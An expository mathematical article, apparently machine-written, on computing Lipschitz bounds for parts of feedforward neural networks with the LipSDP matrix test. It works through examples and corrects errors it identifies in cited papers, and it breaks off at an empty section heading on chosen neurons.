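# Lipschitz bounds for parts of a neural network: chosen layers, chosen neurons and how the bounds combine

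## Lipschitz bounds and the matrix test behind them

A function has a Lipschitz bound L if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. Trained neural networks can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in their input. Image classifiers, for example, have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. A small enough L rules out such changes. Engineers who use a network to control a physical system also want a bound because it caps the controller's gain, which helps them prove that the feedback loop stays stable.

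Most of the literature bounds a whole network, from input to output. The same calculation also works for part of a network, such as the map from its third layer to its seventh, or from a few neurons to a few others. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced the calculation, a test on one large matrix that they named LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extended it to parts of a network in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. The test for each part keeps some blocks of the matrix and drops the rest, so most of the theory is already in the test for the whole network.

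### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Write ‖x‖ for the Euclidean norm of a vector, its ordinary length. A function f has the Lipschitz bound L if

```
‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖     for every pair of inputs x and y.
```

The smallest valid L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Any larger number is also a valid bound, but less informative. A global bound holds for all inputs, while a local bound holds only for inputs in a stated region and can be smaller.

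The networks are feedforward, so the signal passes through N layers in order and never loops back. Layer i has a weight matrix W_i, which maps layer i−1 to layer i, and a bias vector b_i. An activation function φ then acts on each neuron separately.

```
z_0 = the input
v_i = W_i z_(i−1) + b_i     for i = 1, …, N
z_i = φ(v_i)                for i = 1, …, N−1
output = v_N
```

The entries of v_i are the pre-activations of layer i and the entries of z_i are its activations. The last layer has no activation function. The most common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

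The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is easy to compute on a region of inputs where no neuron switches between its zero side and its positive side. The network is linear there, and its constant is the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. But n hidden neurons have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns, and the constant of the whole network is the largest norm over all the patterns that inputs produce. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing this constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for all networks unless P equals NP. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also reports a result by Jordan and Dimakis: under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the hardness of logical puzzles, no efficient method can even approximate the constant well for all networks. Practical methods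 with a guarantee therefore compute an upper bound and try to get it close to the true constant.

The simplest upper bound multiplies. The matrix W_i stretches a difference between two signals by at most its spectral norm ‖W_i‖, and ReLU does not stretch differences at all, so the whole chain stretches them by at most

```
‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_N‖.
```

An activation function with steepest slope β adds a factor of β for each hidden layer. This norm product takes little compute and is always valid, but it is loose. A difference gets the full stretch in every layer only if the direction that W_1 stretches most comes out aligned with the direction that W_2 stretches most, and so on through the network. Luo and colleagues report a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman showing that if those directions were independent random vectors in very wide layers, the product would be too large by a factor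 of about π for each junction between two layers. Trained layers are not independent, so dividing by these factors of π does not give a guaranteed bound.

The norm product bound gets looser with depth. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) generated random networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer and scaled the weights so that the norm product was exactly 1. The LipSDP bounds were below 1 and fell further as the depth increased from 2 to 4 to 8.

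### From a neuron's slope to a quadratic inequality

The norm product discards all information about direction. LipSDP keeps some of it by treating the activation function as a curve about which only the limits on its slope are known.

Take a single neuron and run two different inputs through the network. Let Δv be the difference between the neuron's two pre-activations and Δz the difference between its two activations. If the slope of φ between any two points lies between α and β, then

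```
α ≤ Δz/Δv ≤ β     whenever Δv ≠ 0.
```

For ReLU and tanh, the slope bounds are α = 0 and β = 1. Fazlyab and colleagues, like Xu and Sivaranjani, also use these values for the sigmoid function. They are valid, but β is larger than necessary. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's steepest slope is exactly 1/4, so β can be lowered to 1/4 for sigmoid networks.

A ratio is awkward to add up across neurons, so the next step turns it into a quadratic. If Δz/Δv lies between α and β, then Δz − αΔv and Δz − βΔv cannot both be positive or both be negative. Their product is therefore at most zero:

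```
(Δz − αΔv)(Δz − βΔv) ≤ 0.
```

Multiply out, and write p = αβ and m = (α + β)/2:

```
p·Δv² − 2m·Δv·Δz + Δz² ≤ 0.
```

This slope constraint holds the same information as the ratio. For ReLU, with p = 0 and m = 1/2, it shrinks to Δz² ≤ Δv·Δz, which means that the activation moves in the same direction as the pre-activation, and no further. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope γ instead of replacing them by zero, p = γ and m = (1 + γ)/2. (Xu and Sivaranjani print different values for leaky ReLU. They are a slip, and worth avoiding in code.)

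Every hidden neuron supplies one such inequality. Give each neuron a multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0, and multiply its inequality by it. The inequality stays true, and so does the sum over all the neurons in a layer. With the multipliers of layer i on the diagonal of a matrix Λ_i, and with Δv_i and Δz_i now standing for whole vectors, the sum is

```
p·Δv_iᵀ Λ_i Δv_i − 2m·Δv_iᵀ Λ_i Δz_i + Δz_iᵀ Λ_i Δz_i ≤ 0.
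```

Subtracting one run of the network from the other cancels the biases and leaves Δv_i = W_i Δz_(i−1). We substitute this into the inequalities for all the hidden layers, add them up, and call the left-hand total S. Then S ≤ 0 whenever the differences come from two actual inputs.

### The matrix, and why it proves a bound

The goal is a number F > 0 for which ‖Δz_0‖² ≥ F·‖Δv_N‖², because that gives a Lipschitz bound at once. Consider the expression

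```
Q = ‖Δz_0‖² − F·‖W_N Δz_(N−1)‖² + S.
```

Every term in Q is a product of two differences, so some symmetric matrix represents Q as a quadratic form in the stacked vector of Δz_0, Δz_1, …, Δz_(N−1). For a network with three layers of weights the matrix is

```
[ I + p W_1ᵀΛ_1W_1     −m W_1ᵀΛ_1              0                ]
[ −m Λ_1W_1            Λ_1 + p W_2ᵀΛ_2W_2      −m W_2ᵀΛ_2       ]
[ 0                    −m Λ_2W_2               Λ_2 − F W_3ᵀW_3  ]
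```

where I is the identity matrix. More layers add more rows like the middle one. The nonzero blocks sit only on the diagonal and directly beside it, a shape called block tridiagonal, because each slope constraint connects a layer only to the layer before it.

Now suppose that this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Then Q ≥ 0 for every choice of differences, including those that come from two real inputs. For real inputs S ≤ 0 as well, so

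```
‖Δz_0‖² − F·‖Δv_N‖² = Q − S ≥ 0,
```

and the output difference ‖Δv_N‖ is at most √(1/F) times the input difference ‖Δz_0‖. That is the whole proof. The bound is L = √(1/F).

The multipliers and F together form a certificate. Anyone can check it by recomputing the eigenvalues, without trusting the software that found it. A certificate that passes proves its bound, but a failed attempt proves nothing about the network. Xu and Sivaranjani require strictly positive eigenvalues, although the argument needs only nonnegative ones. Their test can therefore approach the best F but not reach it, which makes no practical difference.

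Finding the best certificate means solving a semidefinite program, which is an optimization problem with a linear objective and the constraint that a matrix linear in the unknowns has no negative eigenvalue. Here the objective is to make F as large as possible. Semidefinite programs are convex, so a solver can find the global optimum instead of stopping at a local one.

A certificate always exists for a network with one hidden layer. Setting every multiplier to the same value λ, slightly above F·‖W_2‖², and making F small enough gives one. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives essentially this argument, but sets λ to exactly F·‖W_2‖², which is slightly too small. With that choice, a network with a single ReLU neuron and both weights equal to 1 fails the matrix test for every F. Setting λ to any larger multiple of F·‖W_2‖²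 fixes the argument.

For ReLU one can do better. The choice λ = 2/‖W_1‖² passes the matrix test with F = 1/(‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖)², and the resulting L equals the norm product. So with one hidden layer, the LipSDP bound is never worse than the norm product, even with a single multiplier.

### One multiplier per neuron, or one per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues' LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each hidden neuron, while their LipSDP-Layer uses one for each hidden layer, so that Λ_i = λ_i I. A network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons has 1,000 multipliers under LipSDP-Neuron and ten under LipSDP-Layer. LipSDP-Neuron also allows equal multipliers within a layer, so its optimal bound is at least as tight as LipSDP-Layer's.

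Using fewer multipliers saves less time than these counts suggest. On a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 735 seconds with one multiplier per neuron (LipSDP-Neuron) and 473 seconds with a single multiplier. Cutting 3,000 unknowns to one saved about a third of the time, presumably because the solver still had to handle a matrix of the same size. Width has a much larger effect, since going from 500 neurons to 3,000 raised the time for LipSDP-Neuron from 5 seconds to 735. The time therefore grew a little more slowly than the cube of the width.

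What the extra multipliers buy is easiest to see in a network small enough to solve by hand. Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, with no biases and

```
W_1 = diag(2, 0.5)     W_2 = diag(0.5, 2).
```

The network doubles the first input, applies ReLU and halves the result. It halves the second input, applies ReLU and doubles the result. The two channels don't interact, and each computes ReLU of its own input, so the exact Lipschitz constant is 1. The norm product is 2 · 2 = 4 because it multiplies the doubling in the first channel by the doubling in the second, although no signal passes through both.

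For the matrix test, p = 0 and m = 1/2. All the matrices are diagonal, so the test falls apart into a 2-by-2 matrix for each channel. With multipliers λ_1 and λ_2 these are

```
[  1      −λ_1       ]          [  1        −λ_2/4    ]
[ −λ_1    λ_1 − F/4  ]          [ −λ_2/4    λ_2 − 4F  ]
```

A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix whose top left entry is 1 has no negative eigenvalue exactly when its determinant is at least zero. That gives two conditions on F:

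```
F ≤ 4λ_1 − 4λ_1²     and     F ≤ λ_2/4 − λ_2²/64.
```

Suppose first that both neurons must share one multiplier λ. The first limit peaks at λ = 1/2 and then falls, while the second rises until λ = 8, so the best λ is where they cross. Setting them equal and dividing by λ gives 4 − 4λ = 1/4 − λ/64, so λ = 16/17. Both limits then equal 64/289, and L = √(289/64) = 17/8. This bound is well below 4 but still more than twice the true Lipschitz constant.

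With separate multipliers each limit can sit at its own peak. λ_1 = 1/2 gives F ≤ 1, and λ_2 = 8 gives F ≤ 2 − 1 = 1. So F = 1 passes and the bound is L = 1, the exact constant. One can check this certificate without computing eigenvalues at all. If x_1 and x_2 are the two inputs and z_1 and z_2 the two hidden activations, Q becomes a sum of squares,

```
Q = (Δx_1 − Δz_1/2)² + (Δx_2 − 2Δz_2)²,
```

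which obviously cannot be negative. It is zero when Δz_1 = 2Δx_1 and Δz_2 = Δx_2/2, which is what happens when both neurons are on, and those are the inputs at which the network attains its constant.

The multipliers 1/2 and 8 differ by a factor of 16 because the two neurons are scaled differently. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by some c > 0 and dividing all the weights out of it by c doesn't change what the network computes. This rescaling changes the norm product but not the best bound with one multiplier per neuron, because dividing that neuron's multiplier by c² compensates exactly. The example is the network with W_1 = W_2 = I, whose best multipliers are both 2, rescaled by c = 2 in the first channel and c = 1/2 in the second, which gives multipliers of 2/4 = 1/2 and 2/(1/4) = 8. A single multiplier for the whole layer cannot compensate for two different rescalings.

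### The variant that couples neurons is wrong

The 2019 paper had a third and more ambitious variant, LipSDP-Network, with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons. For two neurons, let a be the difference between their values of Δv and b the difference between their values of Δz. The variant assumes that

```
p·a² − 2m·a·b + b² ≤ 0
```

and adds this inequality, with a multiplier of its own, for every pair. The idea looks plausible. Both neurons use the same function φ, so at any one input their two points lie on the same curve, and the slope between those points must lie between α and β. But a and b do not compare two neurons at one input. They compare how much each neuron changes between two inputs, and the slope bounds say nothing about that comparison.

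Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and gave two counterexamples. The first needs only a pair of ReLU neurons. Let the first neuron's pre-activation rise from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. The first activation stays at 0, and the second rises by 1. So a = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and b = 0 − 1 = −1. For ReLU the assumed inequality requires b² ≤ a·b, which here reads 1 ≤ −0.5. (In the scaling that Pauli and colleagues use, the expression that should be nonnegative comes to −3. They print −2, but only the sign matters.)

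The original proof goes wrong in one step. Fazlyab and colleagues first correctly prove the pair inequality for a function that passes through zero and that all the neurons share. They then apply it to φ shifted to each neuron's own starting point. When the starting points differ, the neurons no longer share the same shifted function, so the earlier result doesn't apply.

The second counterexample shows how bad the consequences can be. It is a network with one input, two tanh neurons and one output, which computes

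```
f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.
```

Between −π/2 and π/2, this curve closely approximates the cosine. Its Lipschitz constant is about 0.93; Pauli and colleagues put it at roughly 1, the steepest slope of the cosine. Both hidden neurons have the same input weight, so their pre-activations change by the same amount and a = 0. The assumed inequality then forces b = 0, so the two activations also change by the same amount. Since the output depends only on the difference between the activations, it would never change. With this one pair multiplier, the matrix test therefore passes for every positive L, however small. The method can certify a close approximation of a cosine as nearly constant, so it provides no safety guarantee.

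LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid because their proof uses only the inequalities of single neurons. In matrix terms, Λ has to be diagonal. Later authors have mostly adopted the correction. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the theorem with a diagonal matrix and points out the difference from the original, and Luo and colleagues and Xu and Sivaranjani also state it in diagonal form. However, Xu and Sivaranjani still describe dropping the coupling constraints as trading tightness for speed, although the coupled variant's apparent extra tightness was never sound.

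### What slope bounds cannot capture

Even the sound versions can give bounds far above the true constant. For example, a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons, with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1, computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2. The slope constraints allow both neurons to be fully on at once, with Δz = Δv for each, which would change the output by twice as much as the input. In the real network one neuron is off whenever the other is on, but no inequality about a single neuron can express that. Pauli and colleagues (2024) list this kind of over-approximation first among the method's sources of slack and call it essential for keeping the problem tractable.

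In their 2019 paper, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods, CPLip and SeqLip, on networks with five hidden layers trained to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They also concluded that the true constants were very close to the norm of the product matrix W_N···W_1, which they took to be a lower bound on the constant. For ReLU networks it need not be one. In the same small network, the product is 2 and the constant is 1. This example doesn't affect the comparison with CPLip and SeqLip, but it casts doubt on the conclusion about the true constants. The product norm is a lower bound on the LipSDP bound itself, because the slope constraints always permit every neuron to be on. A LipSDP bound close to that norm is therefore nearly as tight as the slope constraints allow, but it may still be well above the true constant.

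### Where the approach stands among current methods

The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues describes a trade-off between speed, tightness and the strength of the guarantee. Norm products computed by power iteration, a quick way to approximate a spectral norm, take the least computation and give the loosest bounds. CLEVER samples gradients near an input and extrapolates to the largest one. It scales well and its estimate is often close, but it isn't a guaranteed bound. Fast-Lip and SeqLip use more of the network's structure, though the review classes both as approximate and usually tied to particular kinds of network. LipMIP uses integer programming to compute exact constants for ReLU networks on bounded regions, but it takes a lot of computation and measures changes by the sum of the entries or by the largest entry, not by Euclidean length. LipSDP also takes a lot of computation but gives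 a strong guarantee, and Pauli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, for Euclidean length, semidefinite programs give the tightest bounds available in polynomial time. Xu and Sivaranjani say that the computation grows exponentially with depth, which is hard to reconcile with polynomial time, but a single matrix covering every hidden neuron does become unmanageable for deep networks. Fazlyab and colleagues avoided this by splitting a deep network into sub-networks and multiplying their bounds. Newer methods solve the same test layer by layer, and Xu and Sivaranjani also narrow the slope bounds to those that inputs in a given region can produce.

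## Bounding the map from one layer to a later layer

For layers p and q with 0 ≤ p < q ≤ N, the sub-network between them maps the activations z_p to the pre-activations v_q. It is itself a feedforward network, with W_(p+1) as its first weight matrix and no activation function on its last layer, so the matrix test applies to it unchanged.

Xu and Sivaranjani state this as Theorem 3 of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, in a form that also lets the user pick individual neurons at both ends. They want such bounds for analysing large networks in modules. The matrix they print has a wrong block whenever the part starts after the network's input, and the resulting number can be far below the true Lipschitz constant. The matrix below is corrected.

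From here on, p is a layer number, so we write the product of the two slope bounds in full as αβ. As before, m = (α + β)/2.

### The smaller matrix

Take a network with six weight matrices and look for a bound from layer 2 to layer 5. This part contains W_3, W_4 and W_5. Between them lie the neurons of layers 3 and 4, with multipliers Λ_3 and Λ_4. The test matrix is

```
[ I + αβ W_3ᵀΛ_3W_3     −m W_3ᵀΛ_3               0               ]
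[ −m Λ_3W_3             Λ_3 + αβ W_4ᵀΛ_4W_4      −m W_4ᵀΛ_4      ]
[ 0                     −m Λ_4W_4                Λ_4 − F W_5ᵀW_5 ]
```

If this matrix has no negative eigenvalue for some F > 0 and some nonnegative diagonal Λ_3 and Λ_4, then v_5 changes by at most √(1/F) times the change in z_2.

The matrix for the whole network has six block rows, one for the change in each of z_0 to z_5. The smaller matrix keeps the rows and columns of z_2, z_3 and z_4, so W_1, W_2, W_6, Λ_1, Λ_2 and Λ_5 drop out. Two of the remaining blocks change. In the top left corner, the identity replaces Λ_2 because z_2 is now the input. In the bottom right corner, −F W_5ᵀW_5 replaces αβ W_5ᵀΛ_5W_5 because v_5 is now the output. With 100 neurons in every layer, the matrix shrinks from 600 rows to 300.

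For general p and q, one keeps W_(p+1) to W_q and Λ_(p+1) to Λ_(q−1), and the blocks are

```
first diagonal block:     I + αβ W_(p+1)ᵀ Λ_(p+1) W_(p+1)
middle diagonal blocks:   Λ_k + αβ W_(k+1)ᵀ Λ_(k+1) W_(k+1)     for k = p+1, …, q−2
last diagonal block:      Λ_(q−1) − F W_qᵀ W_q
beside the diagonal:      −m W_kᵀ Λ_k and its transpose         for k = p+1, …, q−1
```

Theorem 3 also holds when each neuron has its own slope bounds. If D_α and D_β are the diagonal matrices of lower and upper slope bounds for layer k, then αβΛ_k becomes D_αΛ_kD_β, and mΛ_k becomes ½(D_α + D_β)Λ_k. The argument stays the same. This matters mainly for local bounds, where the slope bounds differ from neuron to neuron.

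If q = p + 1, there are no hidden neurons between the two layers, and the first and last diagonal blocks are the same block. The printed definitions give this block two conflicting values, of which I − F W_qᵀW_q is correct. The best F then gives L = ‖W_q‖, the exact Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer.

### How the proof carries over

Take any two vectors of activations at layer p, send both through the sub-network, and write Δ for the differences as before. Stack Δz_p, …, Δz_(q−1) into one long vector and multiply the matrix by it from both sides. This gives

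```
Q = ‖Δz_p‖² − F·‖W_q Δz_(q−1)‖² + S_(p+1) + … + S_(q−1),

S_k = αβ·Δv_kᵀΛ_kΔv_k − 2m·Δv_kᵀΛ_kΔz_k + Δz_kᵀΛ_kΔz_k.
```

Here S_k is the weighted sum of the slope constraints of layer k. After we substitute Δv_k = W_kΔz_(k−1) into S_k, the term with αβ goes in the matrix's diagonal block for z_(k−1), the term with 2m goes in the two blocks that link z_(k−1) and z_k, and the term Δz_kᵀΛ_kΔz_k goes in the diagonal block for z_k.

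The rest of the argument is the same as for the whole network. The matrix test gives Q ≥ 0, the slope constraints give S_k ≤ 0 for every layer in between, and W_qΔz_(q−1) = Δv_q. Together these imply ‖Δv_q‖ ≤ √(1/F)·‖Δz_p‖.

This argument does not depend on how the two vectors at layer p arose. With global slope bounds, the result therefore holds for every pair of vectors of the right size, including vectors that no input to the network can produce. Xu and Sivaranjani ask only for a bound on vectors that inputs do produce, so the certificate proves more than they need, and the bound is sometimes looser as a result. For example, suppose that z_p is the activation of a single ReLU neuron and that the sub-network computes ReLU(−z_p). This function has Lipschitz constant 1 on the real numbers, and the test gives 1. But a ReLU activation is never negative, so in the actual network the sub-network's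 output is always zero and a bound of 0 would hold.

### Why the first block needs the identity

In the printed theorem, the first diagonal block begins with Λ_p, but in the corrected matrix it begins with I. Xu and Sivaranjani define Λ_0 = I, so the two agree when the part starts at the input. For p ≥ 1 they don't fix the value of Λ_p, yet they conclude that L = √(1/F). Their proof is inconsistent because it begins with ‖Δz_p‖², which the identity would give, but has Δz_pᵀΛ_pΔz_p a few lines later and ends as if the two were equal.

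In the full matrix, the Λ_p in the block of z_p is one of the three terms of S_p. The cut removes the other two, which involve Δv_p, and leaves Δz_pᵀΛ_pΔz_p. This quantity is never negative and measures the change in z_p with a separate weight for each neuron. It equals the squared Euclidean length of Δz_p only if Λ_p = I.

If Λ_p is free, the test has no fixed scale. Every block of the matrix is then proportional to the multipliers or to F, so scaling the multipliers and F by a constant c > 0 multiplies the whole matrix by c and leaves the sign of every eigenvalue unchanged. A certificate with value F therefore becomes one with value cF, and the supposed bound √(1/F) is divided by √c. Since c can be arbitrarily large, for any sub-network that has a certificate, the supposed bound can be made arbitrarily close to zero and a solver that maximizes F would find no maximum.

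A network with one neuron per layer shows the failure in numbers. Let all three of its weights be 1, with no biases and with ReLU in both hidden layers, and take the part from layer 1 to layer 3. This part contains one ReLU and computes ReLU(z_1). Write λ_1 and λ_2 for the two multipliers. The printed test matrix is

```
[  λ_1       −λ_2/2   ]
[ −λ_2/2     λ_2 − F  ]
```

and it has no negative eigenvalue when λ_1 > 0 and F ≤ λ_2 − λ_2²/(4λ_1). The right-hand side is largest at λ_2 = 2λ_1, where it equals λ_1. So the best F is simply λ_1, the number that nobody fixed.

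With λ_1 = 1 the result is F = 1 and L = 1, which is the true constant. With λ_1 = 100, λ_2 = 200 and F = 100 the matrix still passes, but the resulting bound of 0.1 is wrong. When the network's input goes from 0 to 1, z_1 and v_3 both go from 0 to 1, so the output of the part changes by ten times what the bound allows. Requiring strictly positive eigenvalues, as Xu and Sivaranjani do, doesn't fix this, because with F = 99 the matrix passes that stricter test too and the bound is still only about 0.1005.

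Taking Λ_p from a certificate for the whole network stops it from growing without limit, but the resulting bound can still be too small. For the same three-weight network, the best whole-network certificate has λ_1 = λ_2 = 2 and F = 1, which correctly gives L = 1. If we keep λ_1 = 2 and optimize the part from layer 1 to layer 3, we get λ_2 = 4 and F = 2, so the supposed bound is √(1/2), or about 0.71. This error is smaller but more dangerous in practice, because 0.71 looks more plausible than 0.1.

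The simplest repair is to set Λ_p = I, as in the matrix above. The description of the algorithms in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* is partly consistent with this, since its list of multipliers to keep starts at layer p+1.

A certificate that someone has already computed with another Λ_p is still usable. It proves that

```
F·‖Δv_q‖² ≤ Δz_pᵀ Λ_p Δz_p ≤ λ_max(Λ_p)·‖Δz_p‖²,
```

where λ_max(Λ_p) is the largest entry on the diagonal of Λ_p. The correct bound is therefore L = √(λ_max(Λ_p)/F). In the example with λ_1 = 100 this gives √(100/100) = 1, and with λ_1 = 2 it gives √(2/2) = 1. It follows that the uncorrected √(1/F) is safe whenever no entry of Λ_p exceeds 1.

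When the entries of Λ_p differ, the corrected bound is valid but can be loose. For example, the two-channel network from the previous section can be the middle of a longer one, with W_2 = diag(2, 0.5) and W_3 = diag(0.5, 2). Whatever the other layers contain, the part from layer 1 to layer 3 has the same certificate as before, with multipliers 1/2 and 8 and L = 1. With Λ_1 = diag(4, 1) in the corner, the best F is still 1 because the second channel limits it. The corrected bound is then √(4/1) = 2.

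No choice of Λ_p gives a smaller corrected bound than the identity. Dividing all the multipliers and F by λ_max(Λ_p) leaves the corrected bound unchanged and makes the largest entry of Λ_p equal to 1. Raising the other diagonal entries of Λ_p to 1 only adds to the diagonal of the full matrix, so that matrix still meets the condition with the identity in its corner.

A quick way to check results from unknown code is to compare the bound with the norm of the product matrix, here W_q···W_(p+1). As with the whole network, a correct test for ReLU or tanh never gives a bound below that norm. In the one-neuron example the norm is 1, so both 0.1 and 0.71 reveal the error.

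The error doesn't affect the whole-network bounds in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, or the bounds from the input to single neurons that its local method uses, because both start at layer 0, where Λ_0 = I. In the paper's experiments, parts start later only when LipSDP is run on ten-layer pieces for comparison, and LipSDP has the identity in the right place. Fazlyab and colleagues write LipSDP's input block with ρI, where ρ = L², and minimize ρ. Dividing their matrix by ρ and reversing its sign gives the form used here, with F = 1/ρ.

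### Weighted lengths and the matrices between layers

A test with some other positive Λ_p in the corner still proves a bound for changes in z_p measured by the weighted length √(Δz_pᵀΛ_pΔz_p). Fazlyab and colleagues remark that LipSDP extends to lengths of this kind. The error in Theorem 3 is to treat a bound for one measure of change as a bound for another.

Pauli and colleagues derive their test in a way that makes this hard to overlook. They give each layer boundary a positive definite matrix X_k, which defines a weighted length there, and require for each layer with input u and output y that

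```
Δuᵀ X_(k−1) Δu ≥ Δyᵀ X_k Δy.
```

The output of one layer is the input of the next, so these inequalities chain together. For a network with l layers, the first and last matrices are fixed at X_0 = ρ²I and X_l = I. The chain then gives ‖change in output‖² ≤ ρ²·‖change in input‖², so ρ is a Lipschitz bound for the network. The matrices in between are free, and the solver adjusts them to make ρ small.

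Cutting this chain at layer p leaves X_p, one of those free matrices, at the start. To get a Euclidean bound for the part, we have to replace X_p with a multiple of the identity, put the identity at the new end, and solve again. *LipKernel* (2024), a method for building convolutional networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound, has the same structure. Neighbouring layers share a matrix X_k, called the directional gain matrix, while the designer fixes the matrices at the network's input and output in advance.

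### Pre-activations or activations at the ends

Xu and Sivaranjani's theorem, as stated, bounds the change in the pre-activation v_q by the change in the pre-activation v_p. Their proof uses Δz_p at the start and W_qΔz_(q−1) at the end, so it bounds the change in v_q by the change in z_p instead. The two bounds are the same for a part that starts at the input, because the paper defines v_0 = z_0. For a part that starts later, the activation function of layer p lies between v_p and z_p, and the proof doesn't cover that function.

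Whether this matters depends on the activation's steepest slope, β. If 0 ≤ α ≤ β, then ‖Δz_p‖ ≤ β·‖Δv_p‖, so a bound L on the map from z_p gives a bound βL on the map from v_p. With ReLU or tanh, β = 1, so the theorem as worded happens to be true once the first block is right. With the sigmoid, β can be 1/4, so the theorem as worded is true but its bound is four times as large as necessary.

The wording is false for SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. SiLU's slope ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1, and it is one of the activation functions that *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* is supposed to handle. If q = p + 1 and there is a single weight of 1, the part from z_p to v_q has L = 1, but the map from v_p to v_q is SiLU itself (plus a bias), which has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.1.

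The same reasoning covers an activation at the far end, since ‖Δz_q‖ ≤ β·‖Δv_q‖. If L is the bound from the matrix test, the four possible combinations are

```
from z_p to v_q:     L
from v_p to v_q:     βL
from z_p to z_q:     βL
from v_p to z_q:     β²L
```

where β is the largest slope in absolute value, so that SiLU fits too. The test can also include the missing activation directly. To start at v_p, put an artificial layer in front whose weight matrix is the identity. The top left corner of the matrix then becomes

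```
[ I + αβ Λ_p     −m Λ_p                                ]
[ −m Λ_p         Λ_p + αβ W_(p+1)ᵀ Λ_(p+1) W_(p+1)     ]
```

and the rest stays as it was. Here Λ_p is free and legitimately so, because all three terms of S_p are present and the identity comes before them. To end at z_q, add layer q's multipliers and an artificial last weight matrix equal to the identity.

When all the neurons in the added layer share the same slope bounds, with 0 ≤ α ≤ β and β > 0, this larger test cannot give a better bound than multiplying by β, even though it treats the activation together with its neighbours. The test has to hold for every combination of differences, including the one in which Δz = βΔv for every neuron in that layer. For that combination, the layer's slope constraints are zero whatever their multipliers, which leaves the test for the smaller part with the change at that end scaled by β.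 The larger test therefore gives a bound of at least βL, and multiplying by β is simpler.

When slope bounds differ between neurons, the larger test can give a tighter bound than multiplying by the largest β, because a neuron with a small β contributes little even if another neuron in its layer is steep. For a layer with nonnegative slopes at the start of a part, replacing W_(p+1) with W_(p+1)D_β and keeping the original small matrix gives the same benefit with less computation.

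Pauli and colleagues avoid the question of where a layer begins by treating the linear map and the activation function as separate layers. For slopes between 0 and 1 their two conditions are that the matrices

```
X_before − Wᵀ X_after W          (linear map)

[ X_before     −Λ            ]
[ −Λ           2Λ − X_after  ]   (activation function)
```

have no negative eigenvalue. The factor of 2 appears because their multipliers are half the size of those used here. A part can begin or end after either kind of layer, as long as the right multiples of the identity stand at its two ends. They give similar conditions for convolution and pooling layers, so the same approach gives partial bounds for convolutional networks.

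### Parts that start at the input and parts that start later

Parts that start at the input share their first layers, so their tests overlap. The tests for the maps from layer 0 to layer 5 and from layer 0 to layer 6 both contain W_1 to W_5 and the identity in the first block, and differ only near the end. *ECLipsE* (2024), the predecessor of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, exploits this by working through the layers in order. At each layer i, it chooses Λ_i using the next weight matrix, then computes a messenger matrix M_i from Λ_i and M_(i−1). Because M_i summarizes everything up to layer i, a single pass yields a bound for the part from the input to each layer.

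A bound for a part that starts at layer p cannot reuse the messenger matrix M_p from such a pass. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes ECLipsE's matrices as layer-wise metrics that telescope from the input to the penultimate layer. So M_p measures a change at layer p by the input change needed to cause it, while a bound for the later part must use the length of the change at layer p itself.

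Changing the first weight of the one-neuron network from 1 to 0.1 shows the difference. A pass from the input sets λ_1 = 200, which gives M_1 = 100. The next step gives λ_2 = 200 and F = 100, so the bound is 0.1. This is the exact constant of the map from the input to v_3, because the first weight shrinks every change to a tenth of its size. But the part from layer 1 to layer 3 doesn't contain that weight, and its constant is 1. The calculation after layer 1 is the same as in the counterexample with λ_1 = 100, where the only mistake was attributing the result to the wrong starting point.

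A part that starts at layer p therefore needs a new pass that begins with the identity at layer p. A network with N weight matrices has N(N+1)/2 parts of consecutive layers, or 1,830 for N = 60. One pass from each starting layer covers all the end points after it, because the choice of each Λ_i doesn't depend on where the part ends. So 60 passes are enough, and they get shorter as the start moves towards the output. LipSDP chooses all the multipliers together for one output, so getting its best bound for every part requires solving 1,830 separate semidefinite programs.

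In software, the safest way to get the identity in the right place is to treat the part as a separate network. The PyPI page for *eclipse-nn*, the published code for both ECLipsE papers, describes functions for global bounds that take only the weight matrices W1, W2 and so on, and assume slopes between 0 and 1. Passing them W_(p+1) to W_q under those names gives the bound from z_p to v_q, with no Λ_p to set.

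## Restricting the bound to chosen neurons

Often only some of a part's input and output neurons matter. For example, a controller's outputs may be separate physical quantities, and an engineer may want to know how strongly one sensor reading affects one of them. For an input set K of neurons in layer p and an output set J of neurons in layer q, Xu and Sivaranjani's Theorem 3 uses fewer columns of the first weight matrix and fewer rows of the last one.

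### Columns for the inputs, rows for the outputs

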